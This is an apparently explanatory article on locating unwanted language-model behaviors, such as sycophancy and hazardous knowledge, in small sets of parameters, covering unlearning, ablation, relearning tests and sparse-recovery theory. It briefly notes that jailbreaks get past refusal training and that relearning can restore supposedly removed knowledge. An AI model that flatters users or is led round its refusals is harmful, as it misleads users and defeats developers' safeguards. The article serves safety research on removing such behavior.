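# When unwanted behavior of a language model can be traced to a small set of parameters

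## What it means for a behavior to sit in a few parameters

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. What it writes depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps until the predictions fit the training text. No programmer chooses these numbers, and few of them have a known purpose. So when a model flatters its users, explains how to build a weapon or repeats somebody's home address, its developers have no obvious line of code to delete. Researchers who work on localization look instead for a small set of parameters that accounts for the behavior, hoping that the set can be removed without changing the rest of the model.

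Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge or behavior. One reason to do this is to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers usually train models to refuse such requests, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal, still work on these models, and that retraining from scratch on filtered data is impractical at the size of current datasets. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can also retrain it to stop refusing. Another reason is privacy law, and Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite the "right to be forgotten" in European and Californian law, which lets people demand that their personal data be deleted.

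An unwanted behavior is easy to remove selectively only if it sits in a few parameters. If the weights that store knowledge of dangerous pathogens also store ordinary biology, an edit large enough to remove the dangerous knowledge will damage the rest. The developer also has to do more testing, because this entanglement makes side effects hard to predict (*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, 2025). In the worst case, the only clean option is to retrain the model on filtered data.

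### The parts of a transformer

The language models in question are transformers, which turn each token of their input into a vector, a list of a few hundred to many thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer affects later layers only through what it adds to the stream, and that addition stays in place unless a later layer cancels it.

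Each layer has two stages. In the first, attention heads work in parallel, each moving information from one position in the text to another. For the token at position i, a head adds the vector Wₒ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Wᵥ xⱼ to the residual stream. Here xⱼ is the stream at position j, and the numbers Aᵢⱼ, which the head computes anew for each text, determine how much each position contributes. The matrices Wᵥ and Wₒ, which are fixed after training, determine what information the head moves. The second stage is a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), made of neurons. At each position, a neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the stream at that position alone. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

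The smallest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has about 8 billion weights in 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Each layer has 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons, for a total of 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. Pruning 0.001% of the model removes about 80,000 weights, which is what six or seven neurons contain at 12,288 weights each. A single attention head has more than a million weights, so switching one off disables about thirteen times as many weights as that pruning does. It is also disputed whether heads, neurons and single weights are the right units, since a network can spread one concept over many neurons.

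Researchers often intervene on these parts by ablation or pruning. Ablation means setting a component's output or a weight to zero and measuring what changes. Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero and leaving them there. For heads and neurons the distinction hardly matters, because zeroing a neuron's activation, or a head's output before its last matrix, is equivalent to zeroing the parameters themselves (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*).

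### What there is to remove

The word "behavior" covers several kinds of target. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a disposition, because the model could give the honest answer but tends not to. Writing working malware is a capability. A target can also be a single fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or a body of knowledge, such as virology, which includes thousands of facts and the skill of using them. Researchers commonly measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of questions related to biological, chemical and cyber hazards.

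A disposition has been removed once the model no longer tends to produce the behavior, even if it still can on request, whereas a capability has been removed only if no prompt can elicit it. Refusal training changes the disposition but leaves most of the capability intact, which is why jailbreaks can work.

Capability and knowledge can also be separate. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ask whether writing malware and explaining why it is dangerous rely on the same parameters. A procedure could remove the ability to write malware and keep the ability to explain its dangers, which would be better for a model that has to moderate content. Elhelo and colleagues treat even a single fact, the capital of France, as one target when the prompt is an open question and another when it is multiple choice. They warn that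 an edit aimed at one format may leave the fact intact in the other.

### Three claims that sound alike

A statement that some behavior "sits in" a few parameters can mean any of three things.

- Sparse dependence: removing a small set of parameters breaks the behavior and little else.
- Sparse storage: the information behind the behavior lies only in a small set, so that nothing is left to recover once the set is gone.
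- Sparse update: training changed only a small set of parameters, whatever those parameters store.

Ablating a set of parameters gives evidence about whether the behavior depends on them. Comparing the weights before and after training shows which parameters the training changed. It is hardest to establish that the behavior is stored in the set, because that also requires showing that it isn't stored in any of the other parameters.

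A behavior can depend on a few parameters even when the knowledge behind it is stored across many. Suppose a library's instructions for picking locks are scattered through forty books on metalwork, and one index card lists all forty. If someone tears up the card, the librarians can no longer answer requests for those instructions, though they can still answer every other request. Dependence is sparse in this case because the librarians rely on a single card, but storage is not, since all forty books are still on the shelves and a patient reader could write a new card in an afternoon. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the library image for a related distinction, between facts that a model never encoded (the empty shelves) and facts that it encoded but cannot recall (the lost keys).

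Now suppose that the instructions appear in only one volume, but that this volume also contains the library's entire catalog. Storage is as sparse as it can be. Destroying the volume removes the instructions, but it also removes the catalog, and the library can't operate without it. The condition "and little else" therefore fails, so there is no sparse dependence.

The update is the change that was made to the model in the past. If a librarian adds one line to the master catalog, directing questions about locks to books the library has owned for decades, the change is tiny but the information is still spread over many shelves. Burning the catalog to remove that line would stop every other inquiry too. A large change can also leave behind a small dependence or a small store, as when a library acquires its only index card or its only book on locks during a reorganization that moves every book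 in the building.

The catalog line also shows why undoing an update differs from ablation. A changed weight usually served some function before the update. Restoring its old value removes what training added, whereas setting it to zero also removes the earlier function.

### Sparse changes and low-rank changes

A change to a model can be small even if it alters many weights. The standard example is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient way of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix W and trains only an addition to it, BA, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank of the change is at most r, which can be as low as one or two.

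At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, and the entry in row i and column j of W changes by bᵢaⱼ. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers determine the update. If none of them is zero, all 16,777,216 entries of W change, so an update with very few degrees of freedom can be completely dense.

An edit can also be sparse but high-rank. Changing only the diagonal of the same matrix, with every diagonal entry altered, affects 4,096 entries, about 0.02% of the total, but the edit has rank 4,096, the highest possible. So evidence that fine-tuning made a low-rank change doesn't show whether the change was sparse.

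Someone who has a copy of B and A can remove the behavior exactly by subtracting BA, which is how Hu and colleagues recover the original matrix when they switch a model from one task to another. Without that copy, setting a few weights to zero won't remove the behavior, because each entry in the matrix combines its old value with a small change that contributes to the new behavior.

### Five questions for every case

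The experiments in this field differ in their models, their targets and their methods of search. The same five questions make them comparable.

1. *Is the set necessary?* Removing it should push the behavior down, ideally to chance level, which is 25% on a four-way multiple-choice question and near zero on an open one. The comparison that matters is with other sets of the same size and type, chosen at random, since zeroing enough of anything will hurt a model.

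2. *Is it specific?* Other abilities should survive the removal. Broad benchmarks are a lenient check here, because damage is likeliest among the target's neighbors. Elhelo and colleagues check two sorts of neighbor for each fact: other facts in the same question format, and the same fact in other formats.

3. *Is it sufficient?* Elhelo and colleagues replace the name of the country in a question with placeholder text, so that the model can no longer tell which capital to give. They then copy in the activations that the chosen components had on the intact question. If the right answer returns, those components carried enough to produce it, given that the rest of the network still worked. Nobody should expect a small set to do the job alone. Orgad and colleagues, who prune 0.0005 to 0.001% of a model's weights, claim necessity for their set and expressly not sufficiency, since a model that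 keeps only those weights collapses.

4. *Is it the only such set?* Suppose two components each hold a full copy of a fact. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other covers for it, and a search by single ablations misses both. Suppose instead that two components work in sequence. Then removing either one breaks the behavior, and each can pass for "the" location. Elhelo and colleagues concede that passing the tests of necessity, specificity and sufficiency does not reveal how many sets encode a fact. Their proposed check is to exclude the components already found and run the search again.

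5. *Does the removal survive a relearning test?* Someone retrains the altered model briefly and measures how much of the behavior returns. A fast return suggests that the intervention cut the route to the information and left the information itself in the weights.

The fifth question bears most directly on sparse storage and needs the most care. Its terms come from unlearning research. The forget set contains the examples whose effect on the model should disappear, and the retain set contains the examples on which performance should stay the same. A relearned model is an unlearned model that has gone through the brief retraining.

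Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let Y be the true answer. An unlearning procedure U has removed the fact from weights θ if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, meaning that the weights after unlearning carry no information about which answer is true. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly. They randomly split the forget set into two groups of facts, neither of which helps in guessing the other, then retrain the unlearned model on one group and test it on the other. Any held-out fact that the model recovers must still have been in the weights, because the retraining did not supply it. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided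 by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining.

The inference fails if the two groups share something. Feng and colleagues warn that retraining can put new information into a model, so the model may learn the material during the test that was meant to detect it. One can control for this by giving the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge and measuring how far its score rises. A negative result is still weaker evidence than a positive one, since retraining might have succeeded with a different learning rate or more data.

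This test works better for facts than for dispositions. A model can't learn when a particular organization was founded by training on other dates, but a few dozen flattering answers may be enough to make a model sycophantic even if it never was before. If sycophancy returns quickly after pruning, the speed therefore means little unless we know how quickly a model without the habit learns it from the same examples.

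## What sparse recovery theory guarantees and what it assumes

A large model has too many weights to ablate one at a time, and single ablations can miss a component that has a backup. Researchers can instead switch off many components at once and infer from the results which ones matter. Sparse recovery, or compressed sensing, is the branch of mathematics that studies when a few measurements are enough to identify a few causes among many candidates. Most of its central theorems date from the 2000s and come from signal processing and statistics. They are useful here because each one states the conditions that the tests and the unknown causes must meet for the answer to be reliable.

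Number the components of a model from 1 to N. Let xⱼ be the effect of component j, meaning the number of points by which the behavior score falls when that component is off. Each test switches off a group of components and yields one reading. For n tests, the standard model is

y = Φx + e

where y lists the n readings and e is noise, for example from the choice of prompts. The matrix Φ is the design. It has one row per test and one column per component, with a 1 where the test switches the component off and a 0 elsewhere. A vector x is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and the positions of those entries are its support. Researchers choose Φ and observe y. They want to know x, or at least its support.

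The model assumes that effects add up, so that switching off two heads together lowers the score by the sum of the drops from switching off each alone. This often fails in neural networks, for instance when one head compensates for another that has been switched off. Even where effects do add up, there are usually far fewer tests than components, which means fewer equations than unknowns. Infinitely many vectors x then fit the same noiseless readings, and only the assumption of sparsity can narrow them down.

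### Seven components and three tests

Suppose one of seven components is responsible for a behavior and a researcher can run three tests. She numbers the components from 1 to 7 in binary, and in each test she switches off the components whose numbers have a 1 in a particular place.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (ones place) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
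| Test B (twos place) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test C (fours place) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If component 6 has an effect of 40 points and the others have none, the readings are 0 for test A and 40 for tests B and C. Writing 1 for each nonzero reading, in the order C, B, A, gives 110, which is 6 in binary. The researcher doesn't need to know the size of the effect in advance, because no column of the table is a multiple of another.

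Now suppose that one or two components might be involved. If component 3 alone has an effect of 40, the readings are 40, 40 and 0. If components 1 and 2 each have an effect of 40, component 1 produces the 40 in test A and component 2 produces the 40 in test B, so the readings are the same. Repeating the tests or measuring more precisely won't distinguish the two cases. A fourth test that switches off component 3 alone would, but only a researcher who already suspects the ambiguity would think to run it.

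The trouble arises because column 3 is the sum of columns 1 and 2. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) gives the general argument. Whenever a weighted sum of columns equals zero, moving some of the columns to the other side of the equation gives two different explanations of the same readings. Dividing the same three columns differently gives a less obvious pair. An effect of 40 from component 1 alone produces the same readings as an effect of 40 from component 3 combined with −40 from component 2, in which case component 2 would be holding the behavior back.

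Noiseless readings determine every k-sparse vector x uniquely if and only if every 2k columns of Φ are linearly independent. If two different k-sparse vectors, x and x′, produce the same readings, then Φ(x − x′) = 0. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2k columns is linearly dependent. Conversely, if some set of at most 2k columns is dependent, splitting it into two groups of at most k gives two different k-sparse vectors with the same readings. Bahmani, Raj and Boufounos (2012), in *Greedy Sparsity-Constrained Optimization*, credit this condition to Donoho and Elad (2003).

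The three tests above meet the condition for k = 1, since any two columns are independent. They can't meet it for k = 2, because four columns of three numbers each are always dependent. In general, a design needs at least 2k tests.

The researcher assumes the limit k. If she believes that only one component matters, she will attribute the readings 40, 40 and 0 to component 3. If components 1 and 2 are the true cause, she can't detect her mistake from those readings. A search over a real model has the same problem. A method that looks for sparse explanations will usually return one, so a short list of components is not in itself evidence that the behavior depends on few of them. It would be better evidence if predictions based on the list matched the results of new tests.

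### Replacing the exhaustive search

Even when the answer is unique, it can be hard to find. The obvious procedure is to try every set of k components and check whether any of them fits the readings. For the 1,024 attention heads of the smallest Llama 3 model, there are about 9 trillion sets of five heads and about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten. Natarajan (1995), whom Bahmani and colleagues cite, proved that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general. A method that solved every case in polynomial time would let us solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time, and nobody knows of such a method. This result concerns the worst case, so the search may still be easy for some designs.

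Basis pursuit avoids the search by minimizing the sum of the entries' absolute values, written ‖x‖₁, instead of the number of nonzero entries. Among all vectors that satisfy Φx = y, it returns the one with the smallest ‖x‖₁. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

The seven-component example shows why this tends to give sparse answers. Component 3 alone can explain the readings 40, 40 and 0 with absolute effects that sum to 40, while components 1 and 2 together need a sum of 80, so basis pursuit returns component 3. Minimizing the sum of squared effects, as minimum-norm least squares does, instead assigns effects of 10, 10, 20, −10, 0, 0 and 10 to the seven components. This also fits the readings exactly, and its squares sum to 800 instead of 1,600, but it spreads the effect over five components. Squaring penalizes one large effect more than several small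 ones with the same total, and absolute values don't. On this design, basis pursuit finds the right component in all seven cases where only one is responsible. If components 1 and 2 are the true cause of these readings, it returns the wrong answer, as would any method that looks for the sparsest explanation.

With noisy readings, an exact fit is no longer desirable. The lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, minimizes

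(1/2n)‖y − Φx‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. The first term measures the misfit, and the second is a penalty whose strength λ the researcher chooses. At λ = 0 this is least squares, and a large enough λ sets every effect to zero. In between, the lasso sets many effects to exactly zero and makes the remaining ones somewhat too small.

### The restricted isometry property

Linear independence is enough when the readings are perfect. With noise it isn't, since two sparse causes can produce readings that differ, but by less than the noise. A useful design has to keep them apart by some margin. Candes and Tao measure the margin with restricted isometry constants. The constant δₖ is the smallest number for which

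(1 − δₖ)‖x‖₂² ≤ ‖Φx‖₂² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖x‖₂²

holds for every k-sparse x, after rescaling the columns to a length of about one. If δₖ is small, Φ nearly preserves the length of every k-sparse vector, and any k columns behave almost as if they were perpendicular to one another. The columns as a whole can still be highly dependent, as they must be when there are more columns than rows.

If δ₂ₖ is below 1, the k-sparse solution is unique, because the difference between two k-sparse vectors is 2k-sparse and Φ can't map it to zero. Candès showed in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (2008) that basis pursuit recovers the solution exactly from noiseless readings if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.414. *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals* (2013) raised the limit to 1/√2, or about 0.707, and proved that it can't go any higher, because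 above it some designs fail when k is large.

Real effects are rarely zero outside a small set. A typical head might change a score by a tenth of a point. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, cover this case along with noise. They minimize ‖x‖₁ over all vectors whose predictions lie within a distance ε of the readings, where ε is a known limit on the size of the noise. Let xₖ be the vector that keeps the k largest entries of x and sets the rest to zero. If δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, the estimate x̂ satisfies

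‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C₁ε + C₂‖x − xₖ‖₁/√k

with C₁ about 12.0 and C₂ about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ is 1/5. The first term is proportional to the noise. Candes and colleagues point out that no method can do fundamentally better against arbitrary noise, since even someone who already knew the support would make an error of about ε. The second term is the price of the small effects, and it vanishes if x is truly k-sparse.

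That second term can be very large. Suppose five heads have effects of 20 points each and the other 1,019 have effects of 0.1. The small effects add up to 101.9, slightly more than the 100 points from the five large ones. Dividing 101.9 by √5 and multiplying by 8.8 gives an allowed error of about 400 points, whereas estimating zero for every head would give an error of only about 45. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual error could be much smaller. But when a behavior depends on five heads for half its strength and on a thousand others for the rest, the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful.

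### How many tests a random design needs

δₖ depends on every set of k columns, so checking a particular design directly would require another exhaustive search. Random designs avoid this search. If the entries of Φ are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, or are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability (suitably scaled), the restricted isometry property holds with overwhelming probability once n is at least a constant times k log(N/k).

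A design that switches each component off with probability one half, as in random ablation of attention heads, has entries of 1 and 0. It equals one half times a design of +1s and −1s, plus a constant that is the same for every test. After estimating the constant, the researcher can use the theory for ±1 designs.

*A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) derives the property from two facts. First, a random matrix nearly preserves the length of any one fixed vector, with a probability of failure that falls exponentially with n. Second, checking a finite grid of vectors is enough to cover all the vectors supported on a given set of k components. The logarithm of the number of such sets is only about k log(N/k), so an n of that order makes failure on any of them unlikely.

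Because N appears only inside a logarithm, a larger model needs few extra tests. For five relevant heads among 1,024, k log(N/k) is about 27, using natural logarithms. For five relevant neurons among the 458,752 in the same model, it is about 57. The number of relevant components, k, matters much more. For 80,000 weights out of 8 billion, the 0.001% that some pruning experiments remove, k log(N/k) is about 920,000. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) shows that random measurements are close to the best possible, since no other set of the same size generally gives higher accuracy.

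These counts leave out a constant factor, and the proven constants are often far too conservative. In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candes and Tao prove that, for Gaussian designs with half as many tests as unknowns, the method recovers supports of up to 0.023% of the unknowns, which is less than one head out of 1,024. In their simulations with the same ratio, it recovered supports of up to about 17%. A researcher deciding how many tests to run would therefore do better to simulate the design than to rely on the proven constant.

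### A small error or the right support

The bounds so far concern the distance between the estimate and the truth, but a researcher who plans to prune components needs the right list of components, called the support. An estimate that assigns 39 points to the correct head and half a point to each of three heads with no effect has a small error but the wrong support. The support can also be right when the error is large, as when an estimate assigns only 10 points to the correct head and nothing to any other. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) separate the two goals and ask when the lasso finds the correct support, including the sign of each effect, as the number of tests grows.

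Their answer is the irrepresentable condition. Let S be the true support, and let C = ΦᵀΦ/n hold the correlations between columns, after scaling them so that each has a correlation of 1 with itself. Write C_SS for the correlations among the relevant columns and C_jS for those between an irrelevant column j and the relevant ones. The condition requires that

|C_jS (C_SS)⁻¹ sign(x_S)| < 1

for every irrelevant column j. In words, one predicts the irrelevant column from the relevant ones by regression, then adds up the regression coefficients, each with the sign of the corresponding true effect. The total has to stay between −1 and 1.

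If two relevant columns are uncorrelated with each other and an irrelevant third column has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, regressing the third column on the other two gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6. When both true effects are positive, the total is 1.2, and the condition fails. If the lasso used only the two relevant columns, the penalty would make each of their effects too small by λ and leave part of the readings unexplained. The third column's correlation with the unexplained part would be 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. The lasso adds a column whenever this correlation exceeds λ, so it brings in the third column. Neither more tests with the same correlations nor a different λ would help. When the two effects have opposite signs, the total is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the condition holds.

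Zhao and Yu ran a similar case on 1,000 simulated observations, with coefficients of 2/3 and 2/3, totaling 4/3. When the true effects were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant column first and never dropped it as they weakened the penalty. When they changed the first effect to −2, the lasso excluded the column at a suitable penalty. In another simulation, they generated 100 designs, each with 32 columns, five of them relevant, and ran the lasso 1,000 times on each design. Of these designs, 67 violated the condition. The lasso almost always found the right support on designs that met the condition comfortably, and almost never on designs that clearly violated it.

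How often the condition holds depends heavily on the number of relevant components. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices like those produced by as many Gaussian tests as components. With 32 components, the condition held in 83% of draws when four were relevant and in about 1% when sixteen were. A simpler sufficient requirement is that every correlation between two columns stays below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, where k is the number of relevant components. For five relevant components, the limit is 0.11. Chance correlations between random ±1 columns are typically about 1/√n for n tests, or 0.1 for 100 tests, and the largest of many such correlations will be higher.

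Researchers who choose their own tests can keep correlations between components low by randomizing the tests. They can't do this if they only record activations while the model runs normally, because components that respond to the same inputs are active together. Sparse recovery could then select a component that doesn't cause the unwanted behavior in place of two that do, if it is active whenever they are.

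The second requirement is that the true effects be large enough. Each irrelevant column matches some of the noise by chance. If the noise in a single test has standard deviation σ, the largest chance match among N columns over n tests is roughly σ√(2 ln N/n). With σ = 5 points, 1,024 heads and 400 tests, that is about 0.9 points, and the lasso can't reliably distinguish smaller true effects from noise. In Zhao and Yu's formal version, the smallest effect can shrink as the number of tests grows, but only more slowly than 1/√n.

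An estimate with a small error can also identify the true support if the effects are large enough. If the total error is at most η, no single entry is off by more than η. When every true effect is larger than 2η, discarding all entries of size η or less leaves the true support. This requires knowing η, so it depends on the bounds in the previous sections.

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, calculated how many tests the lasso needs to find the support. For designs with independent standard Gaussian entries, the threshold is

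n ≈ 2k ln(N − k) + k + 1

As the problem grows, the probability of finding the exact support approaches one if n exceeds the threshold by any fixed percentage, the smallest effect is large enough, and λ shrinks at a suitable rate. If n is below the threshold by any fixed percentage, the probability approaches zero for every λ. In Wainwright's simulations with 128, 256 and 512 components, the success rate rose steeply near the predicted threshold, and more steeply for larger problems. If the columns are correlated, the theorem gives separate upper and lower thresholds with a gap between them.

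The threshold is about 75 tests for five relevant heads among 1,024, about 136 for five relevant neurons among 458,752, and about 3.7 million for 80,000 relevant weights among 8 billion. Each test requires running the model on a set of prompts. Random ablation is therefore practical for heads and perhaps for neurons, but not for tens of thousands of individual weights. Searches at that scale must get information about all the weights at once.

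### Nonlinear responses and gradients

A gradient provides such information. It lists the rate at which a score changes with each weight, and one backward pass through a network computes the whole list. Using a gradient takes the problem beyond the linear model. Ordinary behavior scores do too, because a probability of harmful answers can't fall below zero, and the effects of weight changes stop adding up as it gets close to zero. Statisticians handle such cases by replacing the squared misfit with a general loss function L(x), which measures how badly a candidate x fits the data.

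A candidate that fits almost as well as the truth may not be close to it. *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (Negahban, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2010) explains that how far away it can be depends on the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves sharply upward around the true x, a small excess loss implies a small error. If it is flat in some direction, one can move far in that direction while barely increasing the loss. With more components than tests, some directions are always completely flat. For squared error, there are at least N − n of them.

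Restricted strong convexity asks for curvature only in the directions that matter. Let Δ be a possible error, the difference between an estimate and the true x. In the exactly sparse case, the condition is that

L(x + Δ) − L(x) − ⟨∇L(x), Δ⟩ ≥ κ‖Δ‖₂²

for some κ > 0 and all relevant Δ, where ∇L is the gradient. The left side is the part of the increase in loss that comes from curvature. The relevant errors are those whose absolute values off the true support add up to at most three times their sum on it. Negahban and colleagues prove that the error of an ℓ₁-penalized estimate, such as the lasso's, always has this form if the penalty is large enough compared with the noise.

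For the lasso with normalized columns and well-behaved noise, Negahban and colleagues bound the squared error by 64σ²/κ² times (k log N)/n. The bound is looser when the curvature κ is lower, and it again grows only logarithmically with the number of components N. The curvature condition tolerates correlated columns better than the irrepresentable condition does, so a design can allow an accurate estimate and still lead the lasso to the wrong support. Given enough tests, the condition holds with high probability for Gaussian designs with any fixed, invertible correlation matrix. For logistic regression and related models, Negahban and colleagues obtain a similar curvature bound, but only within a limited distance of the true x.

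Restricted smoothness is the matching upper limit on curvature, and it keeps methods that follow the gradient from overshooting. The simplest of these is iterative hard thresholding, which takes a step down the gradient, keeps the k largest entries, sets the others to zero and repeats. Bahmani and colleagues propose a more careful method, Gradient Support Pursuit (GraSP). Each round has five steps:

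1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current estimate.
2. Select the 2k components with the largest gradient entries.
3. Add the components already in the estimate, for a total of at most 3k.
4. Find the best fit that uses only these components.
5. Keep the k largest entries of that fit and set the rest to zero.

The three tests on seven components show why the later steps matter. The readings are 40, 40 and 0, k = 1, and the estimate starts at zero. For squared error, the size of each component's gradient entry is the sum of the readings from the tests that switched it off. The entries are 40, 40, 80, 0, 40, 40 and 80, so the gradient alone can't separate components 3 and 7. The refit in step 4 assigns 40 to component 3 and zero to component 7, because component 7 would also have produced a reading in test C.

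Bahmani and colleagues prove that GraSP works if the curvature of the loss is nearly uniform over sparse directions. At every 4k-sparse point, the largest curvature along directions that involve the same 4k components must be at most (1 + √3)/2 (about 1.37) times the smallest, and the smallest must stay above some positive number. After i rounds, the distance to the true x is then at most the initial distance divided by 2ⁱ, plus a fixed remainder. For squared error, the curvature condition means a restricted isometry constant δ₄ₖ of at most about 0.15, which is much stricter than what basis pursuit requires.

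The loss doesn't have to be convex everywhere. One of their examples contains a term that multiplies k + 1 entries of x together, so the term is zero whenever x is k-sparse. The theorem covers this loss near zero, but a search restricted to k components would never detect the interaction. The theorem also doesn't cover the shortcut of ranking weights once by their gradients and removing the top-ranked ones, because this skips the refitting and repetition that the proof relies on.

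Nonlinearity is less of an obstacle if the only question is whether the tests determine the answer. In *Analytic Inverse Problems with Finitely Many Random Measurements*, Alberti, Poletti and colleagues (2026) prove that 2k + 1 random measurements identify every k-sparse unknown with probability one, as long as each reading is an analytic function (one that equals its power series) of both the unknown and the test settings. The complete set of possible tests must also distinguish any two unknowns. For five components, that would be eleven tests, one more than the minimum of 2k in the linear case. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the answer. It also assumes perfect readings, so two very different explanations could give results on the eleven tests that differ by less than any realistic noise.

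| Guarantee | What it assumes | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness (Donoho and Elad) | Additive effects, no noise, at most k nonzero effects, every 2k columns independent | Only one k-sparse explanation fits; no practical way to find it |
| Exact recovery (*Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*) | Additive effects, no noise, δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 | Basis pursuit returns every k-sparse x exactly |
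| Stable recovery (Candes and colleagues) | Additive effects, noise of known maximum size, δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2 | Error at most proportional to the noise plus the sum of the small effects divided by √k |
| Random designs (Baraniuk and colleagues) | Independent random entries, n at least a constant times k log(N/k) | The restricted isometry property, with overwhelming probability |
| Support recovery (Zhao and Yu) | Additive effects, irrepresentable condition, smallest effect well above the noise | The lasso finds the right support and signs as n grows |
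| Sample threshold (Wainwright) | As for support recovery, with independent Gaussian entries | Success above about 2k ln(N − k) + k + 1 tests and failure below |
| Penalized estimation (Negahban and colleagues) | Convex loss with restricted strong convexity, large enough penalty | Small estimation error, of order k log N/n when squared for the lasso; not necessarily the right support |
| Gradient-based selection (Bahmani and colleagues) | Nearly uniform curvature over 4k-sparse directions | GraSP halves its error bound each round, down to a fixed remainder |
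| Nonlinear uniqueness (Alberti and colleagues) | Analytic readings, no noise, unknowns that the full set of tests can tell apart | 2k + 1 random tests identify every k-sparse x; no method and no tolerance for noise |

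## Why neural networks strain these assumptions

Suppose two attention heads can each raise a behavior score by 40 points, but together they raise it no more than either does alone. Switching off one head leaves the score unchanged, while switching off both lowers it by 40 points. The linear model of sparse recovery has one number for each head and none for the pair, so it can't represent this case.

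### Effects that do not add up

If each test switches off each head independently with probability p, removing the first head lowers the score by 40 points when the second is also off, and otherwise has no effect. The first head's apparent effect is then 40p points, which is 20 points when p is 0.5 and 4 when p is 0.1. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of p as well as on the head.

Low ablation rates also leave fewer tests in which any given head is off. With 400 tests and noise of 5 points per test, lowering the rate from one half to 2% raises the standard error of one head's effect from about 0.5 points to 1.8. The apparent effect meanwhile falls from 20 points to 0.8, too small to distinguish from noise. But high rates can damage a model so badly that no single head makes a visible difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair,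 Xu and colleagues (2026) chose rates of 1 to 5%. They assume that the effects of the few important heads roughly add up, and they treat interactions as noise.

Some results fit poorly with the assumption that the effects of separate components add up. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top-ranked attention head for math lowered the model's score on a set of school math problems by 28.1 points. Also removing the second, third, fourth and fifth heads lowered it by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. If the effects added up and the ranking were right, each removal would lower the score by less than the one before. Mistakes in the ranking could also explain the pattern.

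The best-documented backup heads are in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. The model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads help copy that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's preference for the right name as a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Removing the three heads lowered the difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

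Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model as a head that does nothing, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them. They instead measure each head's effect before and after removing the primary heads, which must already be known, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

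Compensation also occurs outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated for part of the effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. For example, removing a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit might lower that logit by only 0.2. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

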